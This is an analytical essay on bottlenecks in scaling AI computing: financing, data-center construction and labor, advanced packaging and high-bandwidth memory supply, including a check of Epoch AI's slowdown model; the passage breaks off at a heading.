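Company accounts show what a company had signed by the end of each quarter, not when it decided to spend. Alphabet's purchase commitments rose from $811 billion at the end of June to $924 billion at the end of September. The $113 billion increase was more than twice its capital expenditure in the same three months. Not all of it is for AI, because the total also covers things like video rights (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Negotiations for some of these contracts may have started long before July, so the figures are better evidence of how much a company can sign in a quarter than of how long one deal takes.

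Budgets have moved quickly too. Between January and July, the four cloud companies raised their plans for 2026 by at least $80 billion. In October, Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside providers were late in delivering capacity. Microsoft had money it could not spend on time, so capital was not its binding input.

OpenAI had the opposite problem. In the second half of 2025, Patel says, investors worried that it had signed deals it couldn't pay for, and shares fell at suppliers such as Oracle and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. For about four months, suppliers refused to sign new deals with OpenAI. They started signing again after it raised money, and by March 2026 it had announced $110 billion of new funding.

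Most of OpenAI's contracts run for five years. A gigawatt rents for $10–13 billion a year, so that $110 billion would rent only about 2 GW for five years, compared with 8 to 11 GW for one. OpenAI was using about 2 to 2.5 GW. A supplier that borrows to build a site for one customer has to worry about whether that customer can pay for all five years, so a young company may need to raise money well ahead of its bills before it can join the queue for capacity.

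Anthropic's delay was more deliberate. Patel says it signed for less computing capacity than it could have because its leaders feared bankruptcy if revenue disappointed. Revenue then grew much faster than expected, and Anthropic had to turn to providers it would previously have avoided. By then, according to Patel, suppliers had sold nearly all the capacity due to open that quarter. Raising money may take a few months, but a company can take longer to decide that the risk is worth taking.

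Developers who want to build their own power plants have a harder time raising money. According to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), a plant for an off-grid data center costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity. When grid connections were easier to get, a developer could put together a credible site for a few million dollars. Now lenders want to see a long-term power contract with a creditworthy customer before they lend. The customer wants a believable schedule before signing, and the developer needs the lenders' money to pay the equipment deposits that would make a schedule believable. Delivery dates slip while the three wait for one another.

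Holbrook and colleagues describe several ways around this. Elon Musk's xAI built a power plant for its own use, probably with shareholders' money. Some developers build the data center and the power plant as one package, often at more than $20 million per megawatt. Others team up with a power company, and the customer signs a separate contract with each. The customer then risks having to pay for a finished building without power, or for power without a finished building. Specialist firms such as VoltaGrid bring their own equipment and sell electricity under long-term contracts.

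A richer company can also lend its credit to a weaker one. Rijo reports that Alphabet has given $98.5 billion in backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment, which commit it to pay if those companies don't. Google backs Anthropic's main campus in Texas this way.

The potential returns are high, but these projects are held up because the developer has to pay the first deposit, while most of the profit goes to a customer who has not yet signed. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that an AI company could earn back the cost of a power plant in about 20 days, from revenue of $100 billion per gigawatt a year at a 90 percent gross margin. That assumes every chip serves paying customers at today's prices, whereas AI companies use much of their capacity for research. At a tenth of the revenue and the same margin, payback would still take less than seven months. "Months"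 is a fair estimate for the time needed to commit money when a company has strong credit or a guarantee from one that does, but for a developer without a customer there is no obvious upper limit.

### Epoch AI's case for a slowdown

Even companies that can raise money quickly may not want to commit it all at once. Epoch AI argues in a 2025 essay that this caution, combined with lengthening lead times, will slow the growth of computing.

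Epoch AI expects investors to fund AI data centers in rounds, paying for one expansion and seeing what it earns before deciding on the next, partly because committing all the money at once would be risky. The hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus data center cost nearly $10 billion, so a site a thousand times larger would cost at least $10 trillion, and nobody knows what it would earn. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

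The second part is that each round takes longer than the last, because larger expansions run into slower inputs.

| What the buyer has to do | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
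| Upgrade a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These figures are the basis for Epoch AI's estimate that lead times grow by about one year per tenfold increase. With each increase, evidence about returns arrives later, which delays the next investment decision. Epoch AI's example is OpenAI, which it estimates had over $15 billion of computing in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

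The prediction applies to a company's total computing capacity. Epoch AI thinks individual training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because companies can devote a larger share of their chips to training.

### Checking the arithmetic

A straight line fitted to the midpoints of the ranges in the table, with renting placed at $30 million, rises by 1.0 year per tenfold increase in spending, which matches Epoch AI's figure. The slope depends heavily on the last row, the new fab. Without it, the slope is about nine months.

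The five-year delay is harder to reproduce. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase. At 2.2-fold a year, that takes about 5.3 years, so growth starting in mid-2025 would reach $1 trillion in late 2030. The increase is only 1.8 tenfold steps, so if each step added one year to the finishing date, the delay would be 1.8 years and the cluster would arrive in late 2032.

Epoch AI gets a later date because it lets the delays accumulate, though it doesn't set out the calculation. Suppose OpenAI expands 2.2-fold in each round, a round used to take one year, and no round can start until the previous one is finished. Each round is about a third of a tenfold step, so it adds 0.34 years to its own lead time and to that of every later round.

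| Round | Computing at the end | Extra time in this round | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 billion | 0.3 years | 0.3 years |
| 2 | $73 billion | 0.7 years | 1.0 years |
| 3 | $160 billion | 1.0 years | 2.1 years |
| 4 | $351 billion | 1.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 5 | $773 billion | 1.7 years | 5.1 years |
| First third of 6 | $1,000 billion | 0.7 years | 5.8 years |

If the first round takes the normal year and only later ones are slower, the total is 4.0 years. Epoch AI's five-year figure falls between the two totals, so yearly rounds that never overlap are enough to explain it.

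The result depends heavily on the size of the rounds. Epoch AI also discusses expanding tenfold at a time, which in this calculation would delay the cluster by only one to three years. Half-yearly rounds would delay it by nine to eleven years. More frequent checks on returns lengthen the delay because the calculation adds a full wait for each one, whereas real investors would probably start ordering for the next round before the current one was complete.

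The length of each delay is uncertain too. Later in the essay, Epoch AI says lead times might rise by "4 months instead of 8 months" for each tenfold increase, which doesn't match its main estimate of a year. With yearly rounds, eight months per step would put the trillion-dollar cluster in 2033 or 2034, and four months would put it in 2032.

Epoch AI lists several reasons the slowdown might be smaller than it estimates. Better benchmarks, or reliable laws relating computing to economic output, could let investors predict returns without waiting for each deployment. Builders can also move faster than usual. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes two years. Applying for permits early would also save time, and a government could pay to shorten the schedule. Epoch AI acknowledges there is little evidence on how much time extra money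 saves. It still expects a slowdown, and thinks it could be larger than estimated if the analysis missed a bottleneck, such as the time needed to train workers.

### The record so far

The delays in this model build up slowly, so it predicts only a small effect by now. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on computing at roughly $13 billion in mid-2025. Growth of 2.2-fold a year would take that to about $42 billion by the end of 2026. A smoothed version of the calculation above gives about $35 billion.

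In March 2026 Patel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach 5 or 6 GW each by the end of the year. At $10–13 billion per gigawatt, each would then be spending $50–78 billion a year, which is above even the trend without delays. The capacity forecast could prove too high if data centers are late, but nothing in it suggests that longer lead times had begun to slow the largest AI companies.

Capital expenditure gives the same impression. Alphabet's grew 83 percent year over year in the third quarter of 2025 and 114 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald expects the four cloud companies to spend a trillion dollars in 2027, which would be only about 37 percent more than in 2026. That would be a real slowdown, but shrinking free cash flow would explain it at least as well as lead times would. The model's slowdown comes mostly later, with OpenAI's yearly growth factor falling from 2.2 to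 about 1.6 by 2028 and 1.3 by 2035.

The assumption that investors wait for returns before starting another round already looks doubtful. Alphabet's commitments have grown nearly eightfold in a year, 金融界 reports, and OpenAI has contracted to spend over $150 billion with Oracle on two campuses, in Texas and New Mexico. Companies are ordering for several rounds at once. When rounds overlap, a longer lead time delays the final date once instead of at every step. OpenAI's trillion-dollar cluster would then be about 1.8 years late instead of five, or on time if ordered early enough.

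Because the rounds overlap, companies also commit much more money before they know what the earlier rounds will earn. Some have kept a partial way out. For example, Meta can leave Hyperion after four years, but it may then have to compensate the bondholders.

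## Data-center buildings and the workers who build them

Among the physical inputs to AI computing, buildings are one of the quickest to add, and they are getting quicker. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) used satellite images to follow 138 American projects due to open in 2025. The median project took five months less than earlier ones. The largest campuses took no longer than smaller sites, but this finding is shaky because very large campuses made up 94 percent of the sample, leaving few smaller sites for comparison. Both findings apply only to projects that break ground. Developers had announced nearly 600 projects, with over 30 GW of capacity, for 2026, but by April SynMax expected only about 200 of them, with 10 GW, to open that year.

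### From bare land to a running computer

Each step in the development of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, is well documented. Lancium found the land and provides the power infrastructure, while another company, Crusoe, puts up the buildings (Robb 2025, *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*). Lancium made its deal with the city in 2021, according to Construction Equipment Guide. Land clearing for the first two buildings began only at the end of May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The deal predates the OpenAI project, so not all of those three years count as lead time for it.

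Permits usually take less time than finding power. In Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026), an industry operator says that developers apply for permits at several sites at once, and that specialist firms often obtain them and sell the finished package. In January 2025, Texas took eleven days to approve ten gas turbines at Abilene. Permits may be harder to get for new projects. By August 2026 Texas had a moratorium on data-center approvals, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports a ban on future data centers in Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI and its partners already have a site.

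Abilene's first building is a one-story hall of 482,000 square feet. Its shell cost an estimated $292 million, about 7 percent of the combined cost of the building and its chips. State filings scheduled the shell for June 2024 to May 2025 and the interior work for December 2024 to mid-September 2025. The two jobs would have taken about 21 months in sequence, but overlapping them shortened the schedule to less than 16. Oracle, which owns the chips, began delivering racks in June 2025, three months before the interior was due to be finished.

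Other steps must happen in order. Servers and most electrical gear need a dry, closed room, so crews can't install them until the roof is on. Racks can't run until they have power and cooling, and engineers can't test the whole system until the racks are running. Meta avoids the wait for a roof by installing chips in large fabric tents while the permanent buildings are still under construction. It finished eight tents at its Prometheus campus in Ohio between July 2025 and April 2026, according to Longport's *AWS and Meta Push "Modular" Data Centers*, a summary of SemiAnalysis research. The five earlier permanent buildings had taken two to three years. SynMax considers the tents riskier to operate, and found that Meta's 11 projects were slower overall than the industry average.

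Satellite images don't reliably show whether a building has finished testing, the last stage. Abilene's third and fourth buildings looked complete in March 2026, and Epoch AI counted them as running. In April Oracle implied in a post that they were not, so Epoch AI halved its estimate of the site's working capacity and moved the two buildings' expected opening to late May. For a similar campus in Shackelford County, Texas, Epoch AI allows six months between the end of construction and full operation. The fastest case is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, where training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*.

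### Measured build times

The dates in the table come from Epoch AI's pages on Abilene, Colossus 1, Colossus 2, Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle and Meta Hyperion. Some of the dates are estimates from satellite images.

| Site | Start | End | Time | IT capacity running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | First work at an old factory, April 2024 | 100,000 chips running, September 2024 | 4.3 months | 139 MW |
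| Colossus 2 | Land clearing beside an existing building, February 2025 | First cluster running, October 2025 | 7.7 months | 239 MW |
| Colossus 2 | Same | Third expansion running, June 2026 | 15.5 months | 946 MW |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | First land clearing, February 2024 | Seven buildings running, June 2025 | 16.5 months | Not given |
| Abilene | Land clearing, May 2024 | First building running, September 2025 | 16 months | 103 MW |
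| Abilene | Same | All eight running, November 2026 | 29 months | 824 MW |
| Hyperion (Meta) | Land clearing, December 2024 | Three buildings complete, September 2026 | 21 months | 0 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | Same | First operation, forecast for December 2028 | 48 months | 1,117 MW |

The widely cited figure of 122 days for building Colossus is close to the 131 days that Epoch AI's dates give between the first work on site and 100,000 chips. But xAI started with an empty appliance factory, so it didn't have to build a shell, and it ran mobile gas turbines before it had formal air permits. Most builders can't take either shortcut. Colossus 2 also used an existing building. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that it reached 200 MW in six months, compared with about 15 months for rival projects. At six months it had enough cooling for 200 MW, but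 some of its turbines were not yet connected, and the first cluster started more than a month later.

Amazon's fastest builds supposedly take about eight months. That matches the goal for its new Titus design, but the goal is not yet a measured time. Briefs' *Amazon Is Building Its Next-Gen AI Data Centers In Under 35 Weeks* (2026) gives it as under 35 weeks from breaking ground to running servers. For New Carlisle, Indiana, DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) gives seven months for the first seven buildings, counted from September 2024, but Epoch AI's satellite images show land clearing under way seven months before that.

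At Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, construction is ahead of the power supply. Epoch AI expects the campus to start up when two nearby gas plants do, at the end of 2028. Unless Meta finds temporary power, the first three halls will by then have stood finished but unused for more than two years. The Carnegie Endowment found a similar effect across 20 American projects in Epoch AI's data. Sites that mainly generate their own power take an average of 13 months from start to first working phase, compared with 25 months for sites that rely on the grid. The buildings are similar, so most of the extra year is probably spent waiting for power. Many of these dates are forecasts, and Carnegie's own estimates for new projects are more cautious, at 18 and 30 months.

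Caution about construction timelines seems wise, because even Epoch AI's forecasts have been too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW of total power, including cooling, in February 2026, Prometheus in May and Abilene in July. Colossus 2 reached that level by mid-June and Abilene around the start of November. Prometheus had 676 MW of IT capacity in late November, so its total power was probably still below 1 GW.

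### Why the first building opens so early

A campus is a row of nearly identical buildings, and each can run as soon as it has power, cooling and chips. If the first opens after T₁ months and the others follow every *d* months, the last of *n* buildings opens after

T₁ + (n − 1) × d

At Abilene, the first building took 16 months to open (T₁), and the others followed at average intervals of just under two months (d). A campus twice as large, built at the same pace, would also open its first building after 16 months but would take about 15 months longer to finish.

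When a campus is built in stages, crews can move from one building to the next and equipment can arrive in batches. Abilene's builders also didn't need all the power at once, so a 200 MW substation from 2022 could supply the first two buildings while the main substation was still under construction. By the time the last two buildings opened, the earlier six had together done as much computing as the full campus would do in nearly five months, worth $3–4 billion at the rents Patel quotes.

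Projects built in phases can still run late. TechRepublic's *Stargate’s First AI Data Center in Texas* reports that Crusoe originally planned to open two buildings in the first half of 2025 and the other six by mid-2026. The first building was about three months late and the last about four.

Buyers who can't wait look for existing space. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that the two companies have been seeking sites of 20–30 MW while their gigawatt projects lag. Matching Abilene would take roughly 30 to 40 such sites. Taking over a whole site is faster. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed with SpaceX, xAI's owner, to use all of Colossus 1, and expected to get more than 300 MW within the month.

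### How many workers a site needs

Abilene had just over 1,000 construction workers in January 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Its workforce peaked at about 5,000, according to the host of Patel's interview, though some counts are above 6,000. Digital Watch's *Louisiana AI hub takes shape* reports that Hyperion had about 3,700 workers and expected to peak at 5,000 by mid-2026. Hyperion will have two and a half times Abilene's IT capacity but expected a similar peak workforce, so peak workforce depends on the pace of the work as well as the size of the site.

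Scaling up from Abilene, the host estimates that building 100 GW would take 400,000 workers. For comparison, the United States has about 800,000 electricians. The estimate covers the workers needed on site at one time to build 100 GW once. Adding 100 GW *every year* would take more people, because a campus like Abilene takes more than two years to build. By Little's law, about 240 GW would be under construction at any time.

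Worker-years are a better unit. If Abilene's workforce averaged 3,000 over its 29 months, the campus took about 7,250 worker-years, or roughly 9,000 per gigawatt of IT capacity. At this rate, the 20 GW of American capacity that Patel expected for 2026 would occupy 180,000 people for a year. The 3,000 average is a guess based on only two head counts, so these estimates could easily be off by a third.

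Electricians and pipefitters are the hardest to find. In the United States they usually train through apprenticeships of four to five years, so expanding this workforce takes about as long as building a new fab. Unlike an unfinished fab, though, apprentices do useful work from the start, under supervision.

Raising pay adds workers much faster than training does. Patel calls labor a "humongous constraint" but doesn't expect it to be the main bottleneck, partly because builders can afford to pay so much. They can bring crews to remote towns for three to twelve months and put them in temporary housing. Patel also expects skilled electricians to come from Europe, and American electricians' wages to double or triple again. At an assumed $150,000 per worker per year, Abilene's labor would have cost about $1.1 billion. Tripling that would add 7 percent to the campus's $31.2 billion cost. The increase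 equals about three months' rent, so it would be worth paying if it let the campus open more than three months sooner.

### Moving the work into factories

Builders can also use prefabrication to reduce the number of people they need on site. SemiAnalysis defines prefabrication as covering any part of a building that a factory makes and delivers ready to install. Patel describes two-megawatt power units, cooling systems with plumbing already installed, and whole rows of servers that arrive wired together on one frame. Much of this work would move to factories in Asia.

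Amazon's modular design, Project Houdini, saves more than 50,000 hours of on-site electrical work per module, Longport reports, or about a year's work for 25 electricians. Liang's *Amazon cuts AI data center build time from 15 weeks to 3* describes the same project, but those weeks cover only the preparation of a hall before servers go in. Saving 12 weeks would shorten a 16-month build like Abilene's first hall by less than a fifth. SemiAnalysis estimates that modular designs in general cut construction time by 36 percent, which would bring that hall down to about 10 months.

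The factories also have to be built, and Crusoe has opened one for $200 million, according to The Business Index's *Crusoe Built OpenAI's Biggest Data Center Now It's Betting on Tiny Ones* (2026). Patel warns that switching early may cause delays because the designs are unfamiliar, but that companies that switch late will run short of workers.

### At what scale labor becomes slow

For now, data centers can take most of the electricians they need from other employers. How far this can go depends on the share *s* of all electricians they already employ. The supply elasticity they face is

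[E + (1 − s) × η] ÷ s

where E is the percentage rise in the total number of electricians for each 1 percent rise in wages, and η (eta) is the percentage by which other employers cut back. Over a year or two E is close to zero, since training takes longer. The table assumes that η is 0.3 and that a third of the workers on a site are electricians.

| Capacity added per year in the US | Electricians needed | Share of all electricians | Supply elasticity |
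|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | 30,000 | 4% | 7.7 |
| 20 GW | 60,000 | 8% | 3.7 |
| 50 GW | 150,000 | 19% | 1.3 |
| 100 GW | 300,000 | 38% | 0.5 |
| 200 GW | 600,000 | 75% | 0.1 |

At 20 GW a year, a 10 percent rise in wages would bring 37 percent more electricians into data-center construction, so the supply of labor can still expand quickly. Above about 60 GW a year, the same raise would bring in less than 10 percent more, an elasticity below 1. That threshold would be 30 GW if only half of the country's electricians have the right skills or would travel, and 120 GW if factory-built modules halve the work on site. Beyond the threshold, growth in the supply of buildings would depend mainly on how fast new electricians qualify. If annual additions started at 20 GW and grew 2.5-fold a year, they would need every electrician in the country in less than three years, before an apprentice who started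 today had finished training.

Power plants, substations and chip fabs also need electricians and pipefitters. A data-center builder that outbids those projects for workers gets its halls sooner, but may then wait longer for electricity and chips.

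## Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory

For the past two years, companies that design accelerators have been shorter of packaging and memory than of processor wafers. The packaging shortage eased within about a year, while memory has become scarcer. By the usual rule of thumb, supply of both takes two to four years to expand, so the two shortages should have lasted about equally long.

### Packaging first, then memory

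Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025. Their share fell to 80–85 percent as TSMC expanded during 2025. Their share of HBM rose over the same period. Nvidia's share of world HBM consumption alone rose from roughly 45 percent at the start of 2024 to over 75 percent at the end of 2025.

HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase in the four companies' component spending between 2024 and 2025. Its share of their total component spending rose from about half to two-thirds. These figures imply that their spending on HBM grew from around $12 billion to $32 billion, or more than 2.5-fold in a year. In April 2024, SK hynix, which makes HBM along with Samsung and Micron, expected the market to grow by more than 60 percent a year. Higher prices explain some of the extra spending, but the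 forecast still looks low.

Chinese buyers had been competing for the same memory. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024, worth about $1.4 billion. That is more than the four American companies spent on HBM in an average month that year. New US export controls then closed off most of this trade, which left more HBM for American designers without their having to outbid Chinese buyers. The controls could free up this supply only once.

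Packaging supply has eased relative to memory, but a falling share of CoWoS output doesn't prove that the four companies had all the packaging they wanted. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still called capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026.

The evidence for a memory shortage is more direct. According to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, SK hynix's customers want more than twice what it can supply. Micron's customers receive about half the memory they request, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028*. Buyers who expect to get only part of an order sometimes ask for more than they need, so the true gap may be smaller.

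### Inside a packaging plant

CoWoS stands for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, which is roughly the order of the steps. TSMC prints wiring on a silicon wafer, far denser than on a circuit board. This wafer will become the *interposers*, the thin layers that connect processors to memory. TSMC places tested processor chips and HBM stacks side by side on the wafer and joins them to it through thousands of tiny solder bumps. It then fills the gaps with resin, grinds down the back of the wafer to expose its vertical connections, and saws it into separate modules. Each module goes onto a substrate, a small board that links it to the rest of the server. A newer version allows bigger packages by using small silicon bridges set in resin instead of one large piece of silicon.

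The wiring is coarse compared with a modern processor's, so TSMC can print it with older lithography tools instead of EUV machines. But TSMC does need clean rooms and a lot of equipment for bonding, grinding and inspection. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives lead times for this equipment of at least seven to nine months in July 2026, including production and queue time. TSMC had not yet divided its next orders among the equipment makers. A tool ordered that August would arrive between March and May 2027, and engineers would still have to install and test it.

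New lines also have to pass *qualification*, in which the customer checks that the packages are reliable. Engineers repeatedly heat and cool samples and expose them to humidity to see whether the joints crack. Customers are strict about this because a bad joint can ruin a processor and several HBM stacks that worked before packaging.

Improving yields can no longer add much to the output of packages. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports that CoWoS yields have passed 98 percent, so even a perfect process would add only about 2 percent to output. Almost all further growth has to come from new lines.

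### Substrates and glass cloth

TSMC buys its substrates from other companies. A substrate has a stiff core of resin-soaked glass cloth, with layers of copper wiring on both sides. Ajinomoto, a Japanese company, makes almost all of the insulating film between those layers. The cloth must expand very little when it gets hot, or a large package bends and its solder joints crack. Nitto Boseki, also Japanese, makes most of the glass that meets this requirement.

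A shortage of the glass cloth used in substrates can hold up accelerators even when TSMC has spare packaging lines. To make more, a supplier needs new glass furnaces, which run continuously for years, and more equipment to spin and weave the fibers. Substrate makers must then test the new cloth in finished boards before relying on it. A second supplier would first have to work out how to make the glass, then go through the same tests.

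Demand for substrates grows faster than the number of accelerators because the packages are getting larger. A package that is 20 percent longer and wider needs 44 percent more substrate, and a larger board is more likely to contain a flaw. Higher prices do little to reduce demand, since the cloth is a tiny part of an accelerator's cost. Epoch AI's three main components don't include substrates, so its data could not be used to identify them as the bottleneck. DIGITIMES reported in October 2026 that Nvidia had secured substrate capacity, which suggests that at least one large buyer was worried about supply.

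### How TSMC adds packaging capacity

TSMC planned to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 80 percent a year between 2022 and 2027, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Five years at that rate would multiply capacity by about 19. TSMC's later plans call for slower percentage growth. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives an estimated capacity of 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and a target of 260,000 by 2028. If TSMC reaches that target at the end of 2028, capacity will have grown by about 41 percent a year.

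The fastest way to add packaging lines is to install them in an existing building. In August 2024, TSMC agreed to buy a display factory in Tainan from the Taiwanese panel maker Innolux, and it aimed to start packaging there in the second half of 2025, about a year later. Display factories also need clean rooms and large supplies of power and water, so much of the slow work was already done.

A new site takes at least twice as long. Taiwan's government announced TSMC's first two packaging plants in Chiayi in March 2024. Wallstreetcn reports that volume production began there in June 2026, but also that the plants were still installing tools and were due to reach steady production in 2027. First output therefore took between 27 months and about three years. The plants will add little capacity for AI at first, because they will mostly package processors for Apple before moving on to CoWoS and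 other advanced types of packaging.

TSMC broke ground on a third Chiayi plant in June 2026 and will build more there. Reports of a minister's announcement in July differ on how many more. AsiaOne's *TSMC to add 2 advanced chip packaging plants in Chiayi* (2026) gives two, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park* (2026) gives three.

Some packaging work goes to other companies, such as Amkor and UMC. Amkor has signed a ten-year agreement to package chips for TSMC, with two plants planned in Arizona under the deal. The first had only reached the permit stage by July 2026. Until Arizona has enough packaging capacity, some of the chips TSMC makes there must be sent to Taiwan for packaging.

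TSMC can afford all this. Wallstreetcn puts its 2026 capital budget at up to $56 billion, of which 10–20 percent goes to packaging, testing, photomasks and related work. Even if packaging alone took the full 20 percent, TSMC could double its packaging spending by moving about $11 billion from the rest of the budget, a quarter of what remains.

### From memory wafer to HBM stack

HBM begins as DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers. A fab spends about three months printing memory cells on a wafer. For HBM, it also etches thousands of vertical channels through each chip and fills them with metal to carry signals up and down the stack. Machines then grind the wafer thinner than a sheet of paper, cut it into chips, and stack 8, 12 or 16 of them on a base chip that communicates with the processor. Manufacturers test the chips before and after stacking.

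Stacking and testing need factories of their own. A company that adds DRAM wafers without enough stacking equipment gets more ordinary memory but no more HBM. SK hynix is building a stacking and testing factory, P&T7, in Cheongju, South Korea, and in July 2026 its board approved about $4.8 billion to speed up construction (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix speeds P&T7 cleanroom rollout, keeps overall budget at KRW19 trillion*).

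The finished stacks also have to pass the accelerator maker's qualification tests. Korean newspapers reported in September 2025 that Samsung had taken about eighteen months to get its 12-layer HBM3E, the generation then in use, through Nvidia's tests. Samsung had the factories throughout that time. Nominal HBM capacity can therefore overstate the supply that a buyer such as Nvidia can use.

### Why HBM uses so many wafers

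In 2024, SK hynix said that HBM needs at least twice the production capacity of the same amount of ordinary DRAM. According to S&P Global (2026), Micron now says HBM takes more than three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, and this ratio, which Micron calls the *trade ratio*, is rising with each generation.

There are two main causes. HBM chips are larger for the memory they hold, because the vertical channels and extra connections take up space. Stacking also wastes good chips, since one failure can ruin the whole stack. If *a* is the silicon area per bit relative to ordinary DRAM, *p* the chance that each chip joins the stack successfully, and *n* the number of chips, then

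trade ratio = a ÷ pⁿ

The table assumes that HBM needs twice the area per bit (a = 2) and that each chip has a 97 percent chance of success. These numbers are illustrative, but they give ratios in the range that the companies report.

| Chips in the stack | Stacks that work | Trade ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78% | 2.6 |
| 12 | 69% | 2.9 |
| 16 | 61% | 3.3 |

Taller stacks therefore use more wafers per bit even if the chance of success per chip stays the same. A better process can offset some of this increase. If it raised that chance to 99 percent, the ratio for a 16-chip stack would fall to 2.3.

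Some buyers have responded to the shortage by asking for shorter stacks. 董 reports in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* that SK hynix sees this as a way for customers to build more accelerators from a limited supply. Twenty-four memory chips make two stacks of 12 or three of 8. The next generation, HBM4E, makes up for part of the lost capacity per stack because its chips hold more. If each chip holds a third more, a stack of 8 has only 11 percent less memory than an older stack of 12. Shorter stacks can relieve the shortage much sooner than a new fab can.

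### Taking capacity from ordinary memory

Memory makers can increase HBM output by switching existing lines from ordinary DRAM or by building new clean rooms. Switching is faster because most of the wafer-making equipment is the same, although they still have to add tools for making the vertical channels and stacking the chips. It also leaves less ordinary DRAM for other buyers.

Suppose a company uses 20 of every 100 wafers for HBM, and the trade ratio is 3. If one wafer of ordinary DRAM counts as one unit of memory, the company makes 80 units of ordinary DRAM and 6.7 of HBM. To double its HBM output, it has to switch another 20 wafers, so ordinary DRAM falls by a quarter, to 60 units, and total memory output falls by 15 percent. To double HBM without cutting ordinary DRAM, the company would need 20 percent more wafers, which usually means more clean-room space.

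SK hynix acknowledged this effect in October 2025, when it told investors that prioritizing HBM was constraining the supply of general-purpose memory (The Korea Times, *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand*, 2025). By late 2026, the server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise was reporting memory lead times of more than 40 weeks, according to EconoTimes. Most of that time is spent waiting in the queue, since making the chips takes only a few months.

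AI servers contain ordinary DRAM as well as HBM, so switching too many production lines to HBM would leave them, like phones and PCs, short of ordinary DRAM. This limits how many lines the industry can switch, even if AI companies outbid every phone maker.

Switching wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM also becomes less attractive as more of them switch. With a trade ratio of 3, a manufacturer earns more from a wafer by making HBM only if HBM sells for over three times as much per bit, before counting the cost of stacking. If switching makes ordinary DRAM scarce and its price rises by $1 per gigabyte, the price of HBM has to rise by $3 per gigabyte to offset it.

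Ordinary DRAM already seems to be more profitable than HBM. *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영* (박, 2026) reports that SK hynix expects higher HBM prices in 2027 to narrow the profitability gap, which would happen only if ordinary DRAM were ahead. AI companies can still get more HBM through this route, but they now have to bid against buyers who are paying very high prices for ordinary memory.

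Memory makers can also make more DRAM by taking clean-room space from NAND flash, the memory used for storage. On its June 2026 earnings call, Micron described the industry making this shift (transcript published by moomoo). The shift makes storage scarcer and takes longer than switching between two kinds of DRAM, because much of the equipment is different, but it avoids the wait for a building.

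### How much output has responded to price

The older way to increase memory output was to shrink the cells so that each wafer held more bits. Companies still do this, and Micron plans to use newer EUV machines partly to save clean-room space. But SK hynix told investors in October 2026 that finer processes were adding less and less. New fabs are a poor replacement in the short run. According to Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026*, increasing production at Micron's new sites is less efficient than its past moves to finer processes, and will add $100–200 million a quarter in start-up costs in fiscal 2027.

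Company accounts allow a rough estimate of supply elasticity. SK hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.3 times what it had been a year earlier. MarketBeat (2026) reports that Micron expected the industry's DRAM output to grow by a little over 20 percent in 2026, and NAND by about the same. If SK hynix's output grew by 22 percent, its average price rose about 3.5-fold, an increase of 250 percent. The one-year elasticity is then

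22 ÷ 250 ≈ 0.09

Even this estimate probably overstates the response to price, because output would have grown somewhat anyway. It also applies an industry forecast to one company, and some of the rise in average price comes from selling a larger share of expensive products. But the errors would have to be enormous for memory supply to be elastic within a year.

The supply of HBM alone should be more elastic than the supply of memory as a whole, since companies can take wafers from ordinary DRAM. Most of the HBM added when prices rise displaces other memory, so HBM's elasticity overstates how much total memory supply responds to price.

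### M15X, a new fab on an old site

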